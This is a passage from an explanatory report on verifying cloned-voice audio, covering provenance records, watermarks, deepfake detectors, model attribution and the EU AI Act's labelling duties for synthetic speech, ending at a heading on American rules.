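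Uploading to a platform often has the same effect, because the platform converts files to its own formats and may discard metadata. A platform could check the manifest, convert the file, and sign a new manifest that lists the original file as the source. Listeners would then have to trust the platform's account of the conversion.

An ordinary phone call has no file to attach a manifest to. If someone plays a clip aloud and records it on another phone, the new file has none of the original's history. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of anything, and a signed record doesn't protect a parent who hears a cloned voice on the phone.

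### Finding a stored copy

A copy of the manifest can survive outside the file, in a repository of the kind C2PA describes in its implementation guidance. A listener who has only the sound can search such a repository in two ways.

A watermark can hold the record's identifier, but it needs enough bits and must survive any changes to the clip. AudioSeal's 16 bits can distinguish only 65,536 records, while SilentCipher's 40 can distinguish about a trillion. A perceptual fingerprint is computed from the sound itself and designed so that similar recordings have similar fingerprints. Because it adds nothing to the audio, it works for recordings already in circulation, but it can match the wrong recording. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, searching ten million recordings produces about ten false matches.

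C2PA does not accept either method as a substitute for the file hash. Both can show that a clip resembles a recording that has a signed record, but not that the clip is unaltered. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* warns that an attacker can craft audio or images that match someone else's record.

Someone also has to run the repository for as long as people might want to check the recordings. A broadcaster could do this for its own programmes, and a hosted voice service could do it for its output. The operator can't secretly alter a record that someone else has signed, so libraries and newsrooms could keep copies. But the operator can delete records, go out of business, or log which clips journalists are investigating. The arrangement doesn't suit open voice models, because their makers never receive the output and a fraudster won't submit a record.

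### Signing speech in short chunks

A reporter with ten seconds of an hour-long interview usually can't check it against a hash of the whole file. Ono (2026), in *MERKLESPEECH*, proposes a system for checking excerpts. The publisher's program cuts the speech into two-second chunks and computes a 256-bit fingerprint bᵢ from the spectrum of each chunk. It then computes a digest,

dᵢ = SHA-256(version, recording's identifier, i, bᵢ, settings),

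where i is the chunk's number. The program hashes the digests in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. The publisher signs the root, the identifier and the settings.

An eight-second recording has four chunks, so the tree is

h₁₂ = H(d₁, d₂), h₃₄ = H(d₃, d₄), R = H(h₁₂, h₃₄).

To see how a check works, replace SHA-256 with a toy rule in which H(x, y) is the last two digits of 7x + 3y, and let the four digests be 12, 47, 63 and 30. Then h₁₂ = 25, h₃₄ = 31 and R = 68. A reporter who has only the third chunk computes its digest, 63, and gets d₄ = 30, h₁₂ = 25 and the signed root from the repository. The calculation gives

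H(63, 30) = 31 and H(25, 31) = 68,

which matches. If someone changed a word and the digest became 64, the calculation would give 38 and then 89, which doesn't match. A forger could easily find another digest that leads to 68 under the toy rule, but not under SHA-256. An hour of speech has 1,800 chunks, and checking one of them takes only 11 stored hashes.

An excerpt can mislead even if every chunk passes. If someone removes the two seconds in which a minister says "I would never", the remaining chunks still match, and only the gap in their numbers reveals the cut. The tree is also only as reliable as the fingerprints. Ono acknowledges that two different sounds can have the same fingerprint, which no hash function can correct.

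The program hides the recording's identifier and the chunk's number in each chunk as a watermark. The reporter needs the identifier to find the right record. A chunk passes the watermark check if its identifier leads to a properly signed record, and passes the strict check if its fingerprint also fits the tree.

Ono tested the system on LibriSpeech, with 695 chunks of unaltered marked speech and 90 chunks for each kind of alteration.

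| Change to the audio | Passed the watermark check | Passed the strict check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Mild clipping | 100% | 100% |
| Resampling and back | 100% | 0% |
| Faint noise (30 dB below the speech) | 100% | 0% |
| Filtering to 300–3,400 Hz | 86% | 0% |
| Moderate noise (20 dB below) | 61% | 0% |
| Strong noise (10 dB below) | 0% | 0% |
| Room echo | 0% | 0% |

The strict check fails after almost any change, as intended. But apps and platforms re-encode most clips before a newsroom receives them, so the reporter will often have only the watermark check. If a chunk passes that check but fails the strict one, it may have been harmlessly resampled, or someone may have changed what the speaker said. Ono tested neither MP3 compression nor neural codecs, so the claim that the watermark "survives common distribution transforms" goes beyond the results.

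Neither check wrongly accepted any of 1.5 million two-second windows of unmarked speech. If the windows were independent, the 3/n rule would put the false positive rate below about 2 in a million. But they overlap heavily, and only about 9,700 separate ones fit in the collection. With 9,700 as the sample size, the limit rises to about 0.03%. The true rate is probably far lower, since an unmarked clip would be accepted only if it produced an identifier that exists in the repository.

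The prototype has other problems. Its watermark is strong, at about 3% of the power of the speech, and Ono did not ask listeners whether they could hear it. Reading the watermark takes a secret key, so outsiders depend on the publisher for the first step unless it releases a decoder. The design is also circular as described, because the watermark includes part of the root, but the root depends on fingerprints taken after watermarking. Ono lists the part of the root in the watermark as optional, and leaving it out would solve the problem.

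### Checking which model someone is running

A safety test applies only to the weights and code that the tester ran. A laboratory that tests a voice model should publish the SHA-256 hash of each weight file, configuration file and program, so that others can check that their copies match. A hash on the model's download page can reveal a damaged download, but an intruder could replace both the model and the hash. In a signed release, the maker signs the list of hashes, and users check the signature with a public key they got elsewhere. A valid signature shows who released the files but doesn't show that they are safe.

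A model card doesn't prove which weights a page contains, because anyone can copy the card onto a page with different weights. For example, other people have uploaded VibeVoice with Microsoft's card. A reader should compare a copy's hashes with the original's before assuming that a test of the original applies to the copy.

| What someone changed | Do the weight hashes match? | What a tester should repeat |
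|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Nothing |
| The code that runs the model | Yes | Tests of post-hoc watermarks, consent checks and other steps in the code |
| The file format or numerical precision | No | A sample of all tests |
| The weights, through fine-tuning | No | All tests that matter for the intended use |

A mismatched hash doesn't prove tampering, since storing the same weights in another format changes the hash. Comparing the weights part by part is more informative. BanglaBox's developers said they retrained only one component of Chatterbox. If so, the weights in the other components should be identical to Chatterbox's, provided both were saved at the same precision. Anyone who downloads both models can check this. The comparison shows which parts changed, but only a new test can show whether they still behave safely.

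### Testing a hosted model through queries

Customers of a hosted service can't hash its files. Yue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TTS-Guard*, developed a test for a model's owner who suspects that a service is running a stolen copy. The owner has the original weights but can only send reference clips and text to the service and listen to the speech it returns.

The method looks for two speakers, A and B, with similar voices. It adds faint noise to a clip of A and adjusts the noise over 500 steps until the owner's model treats the clip as B's voice, while other models still treat it as A's. It also makes these adjustments against altered versions of the owner's model, since a thief may try to disguise the copy. The owner then sends the clip to the service with 20 different texts. If a speaker verification network rates at least 14 of the 20 outputs as closer to B's voice than to A's, the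 owner concludes that the service is running the model or a descendant of it.

Across five public models, including XTTS, TorToiSe and CosyVoice 2, 96.4% of queries to the right model gave a hit. The table shows how often queries to disguised copies gave a hit, and how often 20 such queries would give at least 14 hits if the queries were independent.

| What the thief did to the model | Hits per query | Chance of at least 14 hits in 20 |
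|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | 93% | Over 99% |
| Stored the weights in 4 bits | 86% | 98% |
| Removed half the weights | 82% | 95% |
| Trained a smaller model to imitate it | 62% | 31% |
| 4-bit storage plus heavy fine-tuning | 46% | 3% |

Imitation models average 62%, above the 50% that Yue and colleagues treat as chance, but the owner would still miss about two-thirds of them. Heavy fine-tuning with 4-bit storage defeats the test. Yue and colleagues say this takes over 200 hours on a high-end chip, which they compare to training a model from scratch, and it also made the speech noticeably worse.

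The false positive rates are harder to trust. Yue and colleagues assume that an unrelated model gives a hit about half the time. Under that assumption, it would reach 14 hits out of 20 in 5.8% of tests, which is over their own 5% limit. Requiring 15 would reduce this to 2.1%. But they also report that unrelated models gave a hit on only 5.8% of queries, far less than half. Their median score for real copies corresponds to odds of less than one in a trillion, but under their formula even 20 hits out of 20 would have odds of one in a million. These figures can't all be right, so the team's description of the verdict as "court-defensible" is premature. An owner should run the same clip on several services known to use other models and count the hits.

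The test also needs a service that accepts a reference clip, so it can't examine one that offers only preset voices. The hit rate fell to 55% for systems that separate speaking style from identity, and all the tests were in English. The noise targets the part of the model that summarises the speaker's voice, so two otherwise unrelated models might both respond if they use the same public component for that part. The team's comparison with four other models and one commercial service is too small to show how often this happens.

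Anyone can download an open model's weights and make a test clip, so a journalist could use the method to investigate whether a paid service is really running CosyVoice 2. Yue and colleagues don't emphasise this use. A match would suggest where the weights came from, but it would not identify the exact version or show whether the service had kept the code that adds a watermark.

### Certifying genuine recordings

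People who make clones for fraud will avoid any label they can, so an alternative is to certify genuine recordings. A phone or recorder would hold a protected key and use it to sign each recording at the time of capture. This would work without fraudsters' cooperation, and the signature wouldn't depend on which voice models exist.

The Nikon case shows that a certified device can sign something false. With audio, an attacker may not even need a software flaw, because they can play a cloned voice through a good loudspeaker next to a certified recorder, which will correctly certify that its microphone picked up the sound.

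Manufacturers would have to protect the signing keys, renew certificates and revoke those of compromised devices. Editing programs would have to update the record whenever a producer changed a recording, even just to trim a pause. A certificate specific to one device could also reduce privacy by linking a whistleblower's recordings to each other. C2PA lets later editors remove some statements, such as a location, as long as the new manifest notes the removal.

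The greatest difficulty is how listeners should treat a recording without a certificate. Let s be the share of genuine recordings that reach listeners with a trusted signature, and t the share of fakes that do. An unsigned clip should then multiply the odds that it is genuine by

(1 − s) / (1 − t).

If s is 5% and t is close to zero, the odds hardly change. If s rises to 90%, they fall to a tenth of what they were. As certified devices become more common, unsigned recordings look more suspicious. This would hurt witnesses who have old phones or whose messaging apps removed the signature. If one of them recorded a politician taking a bribe, the politician could cite the missing signature to cast doubt on the recording.

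Certification works better for an organisation that signs everything it publishes and keeps a searchable public archive. Nearly all of its genuine clips are then signed, even if few other people own certified devices. The German news programme Tagesschau, whose newsreaders' voices appeared in fake reports, could let viewers look up any supposed broadcast, and they would have good reason to suspect a clip missing from the archive. Listeners can't check a clip of a private person this way, because that person has no such archive.

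## Using detectors when there is no watermark or record

A suspicious voice message rarely carries a signature, and often nobody can find a watermark in it. A detector needs neither because it analyzes only the sound. Anyone can run one on any recording, including a clone from a model whose maker never marked its output. But error rates depend heavily on how closely the recording resembles the detector's training recordings.

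### How developers train and score a detector

Developers train a detector on recordings labelled as genuine or fake. In a common design, a large network pre-trained on unlabelled speech, such as XLS-R, turns a few seconds of sound into a series of numbers. A smaller network, such as AASIST, turns these into one score for "fake" and one for "genuine". Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, a study from Microsoft, combine the two as

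s = 0.5 × (score for fake − score for genuine).

Training adjusts the detector until its score, s, is high for most fakes and low for most genuine recordings. The developers then measure the equal error rate (EER) on recordings they left out of training.

This training rewards any difference between the two groups, even one that has nothing to do with synthesis. A well-known example comes from the ASVspoof challenges, whose public data many researchers use to compare detectors. *The Watermark Shortcut* (Nicolas Müller and Pascal Debus) cites earlier work finding that the length of the silence before and after the speech is enough to guess the label with up to 85% accuracy. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports an EER of 1.9% for AASIST on ASVspoof 2019, while *The Watermark Shortcut* reports 13.8% for the same design trained with the silence trimmed. The training runs may have differed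 in other ways, but silence probably explains much of the lower figure.

Detectors can also fail on speech from new generators. The fakes in ASVspoof 2019 come from systems built in 2018 or earlier. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes speech from a new kind of generator as a fundamental difficulty for detectors, and adds that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake. However, a clone that a detector misses may still have detectable flaws. *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026) reports that existing detectors made more errors after an update to the open model F5-TTS, but that a detector retrained on the new output learned to recognise it. A claim that a detector "catches 99% of deepfakes" therefore needs to include the date of the test and the generators it covered.

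### Results on recent voice models

*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors on clones from 18 open models. For each model, it compared 300 clones with 300 genuine English recordings. The table shows some of the results.

| Voice model | Median EER of the nine detectors | Range for the middle half of detectors |
|---|---|---|
| OZSpeech | 0.7% | 0–1% |
| XTTS-v2 | 5.0% | 1–8% |
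| FishSpeech | 8.0% | 5–14% |
| VibeVoice | 22.7% | 21–38% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 34.0% | 30–41% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 41.3% | 29–46% |

At an EER of 41.3%, a detector misses 124 of the 300 Qwen3-TTS clones and wrongly flags 124 of the 300 genuine recordings, only slightly better than guessing. An average over all 18 models would hide this result. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) found a similar gap in clips that combined fake speech with genuine background sound. Four detectors had EERs of 37% to 50% on speech from the SoulX generator, but 3% to 10% on fakes from two established collections.

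Commercial detectors do much better, at least on clean English speech. Podonos runs a leaderboard with 4,524 short clips, half genuine and half from about 25 generators, including ElevenLabs and Chatterbox, and keeps the labels private. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) describe the results of 29 October 2026 in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Thirteen of the 28 systems classified at least 95% of the clips correctly. Neural Defend's two detectors led with three errors each. Ten older open detectors scored between 48% and 70%, and one of them labelled every clip as fake. Pella Research's pellav2, which anyone can download, reached 95.8%.

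The report comes from the winning company, which ran its detectors itself and sent Podonos the predictions. Keeping the labels private also gives the test only limited protection, because the genuine half comes from three public speech collections. A vendor may have trained on the same recordings, and a dishonest one could identify them by matching files. There is no evidence that any vendor did so, but a test with unpublished genuine recordings would be more convincing. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* acknowledges that the test covers only English and will become outdated as new generators appear.

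The ranking also doesn't show how much the detectors differ in the kinds of error they make. Hive flagged only 2.4% of genuine clips but missed 30.5% of the fakes. Reality Defender missed 3.6% of fakes but flagged 53.7% of the genuine clips it accepted. It also rejected 17.2% of all files, including every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds. A bank that used it with these settings would turn away many real customers. A good detector is still more accurate than human listeners. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), people correctly judged 71% of fakes and 64% of genuine clips, while a detector was right 94.5% of the time.

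### Phone calls and social media

Social media clips are harder for detectors to classify than studio recordings because they have background noise and platforms have compressed them, sometimes more than once. Li and colleagues collected 24,529 short clips of 180 public figures, in 14 languages, from seven platforms. A detector combining XLS-R and AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019, had an EER of 0.15% on the ASVspoof 2019 test set, 7.3% on an older set of English YouTube recordings, and 49.4% on the new clips. The team also trained the same design on seven other collections, and the best version had an EER of 27.7% on the new clips.

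Accuracy figures can hide such a failure. The version trained on ASVspoof 5 correctly classified 74.9% of the new clips, but 74.1% of them were genuine, so labelling every clip genuine would have been almost as accurate. Its EER was 42.9%.

Results also varied by language without a consistent pattern. AASIST on its own had an EER of 5% in Hungarian and 54% in Ukrainian. Another detector had an EER of 1% in Hebrew and 80% in French, which means it usually rated the genuine French clips as more suspicious than the fakes. These figures are rough because some languages had few clips. Li and colleagues also had to infer some labels from content that contradicted a speaker's known views. These results don't show how the best commercial detectors of late 2026 would perform, but a vendor that claims to cover "all languages" should publish an error rate for each.

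Call software also changes speech, by suppressing noise and filling gaps left by missing data. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent English and Chinese speech through Zoom, WeChat, Telegram and four other services. A detector trained on the original files had an EER of 5.4% on untransmitted speech and 13.8% on transmitted speech. Training it on matched pairs of original and transmitted speech lowered these figures to 4.8% and 6.8%. Detectors trained on eight public collections had EERs of 34% to 50% overall. Their EERs were almost as high on the untransmitted files, so call software was not the main cause of their errors.

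Delgado and colleagues tested detectors on ordinary phone calls. Eighty volunteers acted out genuine and fraudulent calls to a call centre. In the fraudulent calls, they either fed cloned speech directly into the phone or played it through a loudspeaker. With the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine speech, the team's preferred detector caught 88.2% of the fakes fed in directly and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. The test had 1,143 genuine segments, so the 1% is based on about 11 false alarms. Adding realistic phone recordings to the training data helped more than using a larger network.

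A low EER did not guarantee good results at such a strict threshold. On most of the ASVspoof 5 test set, the same detector had an EER of 3.8%, but at a false positive rate of 1% it missed 33.8% of the fakes.

Neural codecs may cause more false alarms. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that codecs designed to preserve the sound of speech caused errors mainly on genuine recordings. Podonos has prepared phone versions of its clips but had published no results for them by the end of October 2026, so a high place on its leaderboard is weak evidence that a detector works on phone calls.

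### When a detector learns the watermark

Watermarks can mislead a detector even if nobody designed it to look for them. If developers collect fakes from models that mark their output by default, such as Chatterbox, and genuine speech without marks, the watermark becomes another difference between fake and genuine clips, like silence. Müller and Debus tested this in June 2026 by training two AASIST detectors on ASVspoof 2019. The only difference was that they added the PerTh watermark to every fake in one detector's training data. They trained each detector three times and tested it on 71,237 clips. The table gives the average EERs.

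| Test audio | Trained without watermarks | Trained with PerTh on every fake |
|---|---|---|
| PerTh on fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| No watermarks | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| PerTh on genuine speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| PerTh on both | 12.9% | 17.4% |

The detector trained with PerTh performed extremely well when the fakes carried the mark. Without the marks, it missed 80% of fakes at its normal threshold, compared with 37% for the other detector. When Müller and Debus marked the genuine speech instead, it wrongly flagged 58% of that speech as fake, compared with 0.3% for the other detector. Its equal error rate (EER) of 74.6% means that it generally scored marked genuine speech as more likely to be fake than unmarked fakes. It was also about nine percentage points worse on two other collections that contained no PerTh marks. Two other detector designs showed the same pattern.

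In the last row of the table, where both groups are marked, the detector flagged 58% of genuine recordings at its normal threshold. The EER is lower, at 17.4%, only because it is calculated with the threshold moved to suit the marked audio.

Marking every fake in the training data is an extreme case, so Müller and Debus also tested a commercial detector through its public interface. They used 100 genuine English clips for each watermark.

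| Watermark added to genuine speech | Share flagged as fake |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| PerTh | 13% |
| SilentCipher | 10% |
| AudioSeal | 7% |
| WavMark | 0% |
| All four | 8% |

The vendor, which the paper does not name, confirmed that its training data included a lot of PerTh-marked speech. With only 100 clips, the three extra false alarms for AudioSeal could easily be chance. The nine for PerTh are stronger evidence, especially alongside the vendor's explanation. The detector still caught nearly all fakes without the watermark, so it had evidently learned other signs of synthesis as well. The practical danger here was therefore false alarms on genuine recordings.

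The remedy is to watermark both the genuine and the fake recordings used for training. Müller and Debus retrained AASIST on the original data plus a copy in which every recording carried the PerTh watermark. The EER on unmarked audio fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to that of a detector trained without watermarks, and adding the watermark to genuine speech changed the false positive rate by less than one percentage point. They tested only PerTh, so a developer would need to repeat the test for other common watermarks.

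Müller works for both the Fraunhofer AISEC research institute and Resemble AI, which makes PerTh and sells detectors. The finding is unfavorable to PerTh, but independent confirmation would still be useful. The team has published matched clips with and without watermarks, so a buyer can run them through any detector and count the extra false alarms.

### Identifying the system behind a clip

Investigators can go beyond detection and try to identify the system that generated a clip, which is called attribution. The usual method is to train a classifier on labelled speech from many systems. Because developers often train these classifiers only on synthetic speech, a classifier may attribute a genuine recording to a voice model. Investigators should therefore establish that the clip is fake before using one.

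*FakeMark* (Ge, Wang and Yamagishi, 2025) combines attribution with watermarking. It trains a watermark generator together with a classifier that learns both to identify the source system from the traces left in unmarked speech and to read the system's label from marked speech. Each system's watermark therefore becomes associated with that system's traces. If compression destroys one kind of evidence, the classifier may still be able to use the other.

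On unedited clips from the collection used in training, FakeMark identified the right system every time. The team then tested it on clips from two other collections, made with five of the same system designs. The accuracy of two ordinary classifiers fell to 7% and 12%, about the same as guessing among the 12 possible answers. FakeMark stayed at 100%, as did the ordinary watermarks AudioSeal and Timbre. Without the watermark, FakeMark's classifier was only 5% or 6% accurate, so FakeMark's success on these clips came almost entirely from the watermark.

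FakeMark is therefore of little use for a clip whose maker did not add the watermark. Background noise cut its accuracy on the other collections to about 60%, and the WavTokenizer codec cut it to 6% or 11%, depending on the version. Ge and colleagues did not test system designs that were missing from the training data. They also added randomly chosen marks, and the classifier read those correctly too on unedited audio, so someone with the marking program could probably make one system's speech look like another's.

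Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026), in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, tested how a classifier handles speech from unfamiliar systems. It compares four seconds of speech with stored examples from 44 families of related systems, and labels the speech "unknown" if the best match is not clearly better than the second best. On English speech from those families, it identified the right family in over 99% of cases. A version trained to identify the exact model was right in about 87%.

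The team then tested the classifier on speech from 11 families absent from its training data. It correctly labeled 69% of these clips "unknown" on average, including 70% of those from VibeVoice but only 2.4% of those from Veena. It matched 99.7% of Veena's clips to a version of another model, Orpheus, probably because both build on the same language model. If a newsroom received as many clips from Veena as from that version of Orpheus, an "Orpheus" result would be right only about half the time.

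Phone audio is likely to make attribution even harder, because the most useful traces for 38 of the 44 families were centred above 3,000 Hz and a traditional phone line carries little above 3,400 Hz. Language also affects accuracy, which averaged about 61% across 38 other languages but rose to 89% when the team left out four families trained on a single speaker.

Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Anchoring the Unknown*, naming the right group of related models for 99.8% of clips from 110 known groups. With the threshold set to catch 95% of clips from unknown systems, their method wrongly rejected only 2% of clips from known ones. But the test included just ten unknown systems, and the team left real-world recordings to future work. The same team matched clips to written descriptions of systems in *Towards Zero-Shot Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Audio-Text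 Contrastive Retrieval* (2026). When this method missed the exact model, it often found one that shared a component with it, which is useful as a lead.

An investigator should therefore meet a high standard before publicly naming a model. The classifier's candidates should include close relatives of the suspected model. The classifier should also wrongly name that model on fewer than about 1% of clips from other systems, when those clips have been compressed in the same way as the suspect clip. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 300 clips without a wrong match. The clips should come from many systems, because the classifier tends to misidentify clips from the same system together, as it did with Veena's. The investigator should also have separate evidence, such as an account record or project files on a suspect's computer. Without all this, the investigator can fairly say only that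 the clip is "similar to speech from the Orpheus family", and even a correct model name does not identify the person who used the software.

### What to do with a suspect clip or call

How much a detector's flag is worth depends on its error rates for that kind of audio. It multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by

d / f,

where d is the share of fakes that the detector flags and f is the share of genuine recordings that it flags. For the phone calls with loudspeakers in Delgado and colleagues' test, this is 76.3/1, or about 76. For a typical detector in Jin and colleagues' test of Qwen3-TTS, it is 58.7/41.3, or about 1.4. An editor who thought a clip was equally likely to be genuine or fake should be about 99% sure after the first flag, but only 59% sure after the second. As with watermarks, many flags will be wrong if fakes are rare.

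A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two detectors each flag 5% of genuine clips and miss 20% of fakes. If their errors are independent, requiring both to flag a clip cuts the false positive rate to 0.25% but raises the miss rate to 36%. If they always make the same errors, the second adds nothing. It is therefore better to use detectors from different developers, trained on different data.

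A careful check might go as follows:

1. If the caller wants money or a password, hang up and call the person back on a number already known to be theirs. Analysis can wait.
2. Preserve the original. Ask the recipient for the file itself, not a forwarded copy or a screen recording. Record who received it, when and through which app, compute its hash, and work on a copy. For a call, keep any voicemail and the call log.
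3. Look for signed records and watermarks, and list every watermark tested. Search for earlier or longer versions of the clip. If a watermark turns up, remember that it may also have caused a detector to flag the sound, so the two results may not be independent.
4. Collect genuine recordings of the same speaker and make clones with several current models, if the speaker agrees. Send all of them through the same app or phone line as the suspect clip. Run at least two detectors on this set and on the clip, with thresholds fixed in advance.
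5. Report the result together with the error rate. For example: "Both detectors flagged the clip. They also flagged 6 of 200 genuine recordings sent through the same app." If no suitable recordings exist, say that the error rate for this kind of audio is unknown.
6. Confirm through a separate channel. Ask the supposed speaker, others who were present, or the organisation that supposedly made the recording. A denial is not proof, so look for evidence such as travel records or a second recording of the event. If nothing settles the matter, describe the clip as unverified, whatever score the detectors gave it.

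## Checking a release against the law

Detectors often fail to establish whether a recording is synthetic, so lawmakers have begun to require the people who generate or publish synthetic speech to label it. Up to four parties can be involved in getting speech from an open voice model to a listener: the maker who trains the model, the site that hosts its weights, the company that builds a service on it, and the person who publishes the audio. Laws divide the duties among them differently, so a claim such as "this model complies with the AI Act" is too vague to check. The checker first has to determine which party has a duty, under which law, and since when.

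### Article 50 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the main duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it in the EU under its own name, even for free. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. A deployer uses a system for professional purposes, and Article 50(4) requires it to disclose any deepfakes it makes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give a podcast with cloned voices of its regular presenters as an example of a deepfake. A cloned voice for a fictional character is not a deepfake, as long as nobody is misled about who is narrating.

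The deployer can't rely on the provider's watermark, because listeners don't notice it. For audio without pictures, the deployer needs an audible disclaimer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The European Commission holds that a provider's mark does not satisfy Article 50(2) without a means of detecting it. The VibeVoice model card would be hard to defend by that standard, because it promised a verifiable watermark but gave only an email address.

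Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with Article 50(2). That period has ended (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Deployers had no such extension. Audio generated before 2 August needs no mark, but a provider can no longer use the age of its system as an excuse for new unmarked output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

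A ban relevant to harassment came the same day. The new provision, which Jarovsky quotes, covers AI systems that generate realistic sexual audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A watermark or label does not make such audio lawful.

Individuals who clone a voice for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to label the result, even if they post it on social media, but the provider still has to mark it. Older summaries can mislead on this point. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) described draft guidelines under which an individual might have had to disclose a deepfake on a matter of public interest. The final example omits that qualification. Someone who makes a living from fraud is not exempt, because regular economic gain makes an activity professional.

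The European Commission lists realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the outputs that need a mark, but it exempts assistive technology that only transforms a disabled person's own input so that they can communicate. Custom neural voices are one of its examples. A provider therefore does not have to mark speech that a patient with motor neurone disease produces through a clone of their own voice, which removes one objection to watermarking by default.

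These interpretations are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission said in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, that the guidelines would apply only after it had formally adopted them in all the EU's languages.

### How Article 50 treats open weights

The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 50. A provider whose system produces unmarked speech therefore can't use its open-source status as a defence.

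Under recital 97 of the Act, however, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission therefore considers models and tools that are not themselves systems to be outside Article 50, and only encourages their makers to build in marking.

Two releases of the same weights can therefore have different legal positions. A page with only weights and configuration files offers a model. A downloadable program in which the user uploads a clip, types a sentence and saves the speech is probably a system, and whoever offers a system in the EU under their own name must make sure it marks its output. Many open voice models fall somewhere between, with weights, a library and a short example script. The guidelines don't say which of these releases count as systems, so a maker who declares one "outside Article 50" is giving a legal opinion. The distinction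 also gives makers a reason to publish less, even though a programmer can add a simple interface in an afternoon.

The Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Its duties apply once people use the system or its output for anything else, even if the release carries a "research only" notice.

Under the guidelines, platforms and broadcasters that merely pass on other people's synthetic content are not deployers. The guidelines do not discuss sites that host model weights. Such a site normally neither develops the model nor offers it under its own name, so it has no obvious duty under Article 50 to mark anything. That could change if the site ran the model for visitors under its own brand.

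### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 10 June 2026) turns Article 50's general wording into concrete measures. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed it as adequate. Under the Code, audio normally needs both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, which is meant to remain if the metadata is lost. Signatories may add fingerprints or logs of the output, but these are not enough on their own.

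The Code's allowances for open models weaken both layers. Signatories must normally keep their signing keys secret, but not where the software runs locally and can't protect a key. This exception is realistic, because a program that signs files on a user's computer needs access to a key, which a capable user can extract. But that user can then sign any recording, including a genuine one, as the model's output. Signatories must also forbid users to remove metadata marks, but for open-source releases a warning in the documentation is enough.

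The Code (Bontcheva and colleagues) allows watermarks to be added during generation or afterwards. It encourages makers to watermark at the model level but does not require it, and Freshfields notes that the drafts were stricter. A company can therefore follow the Code and still publish a program whose watermarking step any user can delete.

The rules on detection are more demanding. Signatories must provide a detector free of charge, as a public specification, a program or an online service. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but journalists, researchers and regulators always get unlimited free checks. A newspaper could submit thousands of clips and measure the error rates itself. An online detector must delete each clip after checking it, which reduces the risk of revealing an investigation to the provider. It must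 also supply, on request, a signed result with the time and a hash of the file.

By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detectors work together. One option is a public "signpost" in the audio that indicates which detector to use, so a newsroom doesn't have to try them all.

### Which voice companies have signed

On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the providers' section, including Resemble AI, Mistral, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. ElevenLabs, Kyutai, Alibaba, Fish Audio and the hosting site Hugging Face were not on the list.

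A company does not break the law merely by being absent from the list of signatories. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says that non-signatories have to show that they comply in other ways, may have to compare their measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions from regulators.

A signature is also limited evidence about any one product, because the list names only companies. Mistral's signature commits it for the generative systems it offers in the EU, but doesn't add a watermark to the Voxtral TTS weights that people have been downloading since March. A better check is to ask a signatory for the detector that covers a particular voice product. If the company offers that product to the European public and can't point to a detector, it should explain why.

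### Why compliance is not evidence of a robust watermark

The Code has a good list of robustness tests. Signatories have to consider compression, noise, cropping, changes of pitch and speed, and playback with re-recording. They must also assess deliberate attempts to remove, copy or alter the mark. But the Code sets no maximum error rate for any of these tests, and both the Act and the Code require robustness only as far as it is technically feasible, with allowance for cost and the state of the art.

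Changes of pitch defeated all nine watermarks that Wen and colleagues tested. The European Commission does not expect providers to use techniques that nobody has yet developed. If a provider finds the same weakness in its own watermark and no available product does better, it may well comply with the law even though anyone can remove the watermark with an audio editor.

The provider also chooses much of the test. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories can use internal ones, and they do not have to involve outside experts (Bontcheva et al.). If one company reports detecting 99% of clips after mild MP3 compression and another reports 60% after a harsh neural codec, the second company's watermark could easily be the stronger one. Regulators can request the documentation, but the Code's testing measures do not oblige a signatory to publish its results.

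The Code applies its quality requirements to the marking techniques together, not to each one separately. Signed metadata may account for much of the result in a test on untouched files, then disappear when a messaging app converts the clip. The Commission's finding that the Code is "adequate" applies to the Code as a way to show compliance, not to any particular watermark. Garina points out that even following the Code does not guarantee compliance with the Act.

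### American rules

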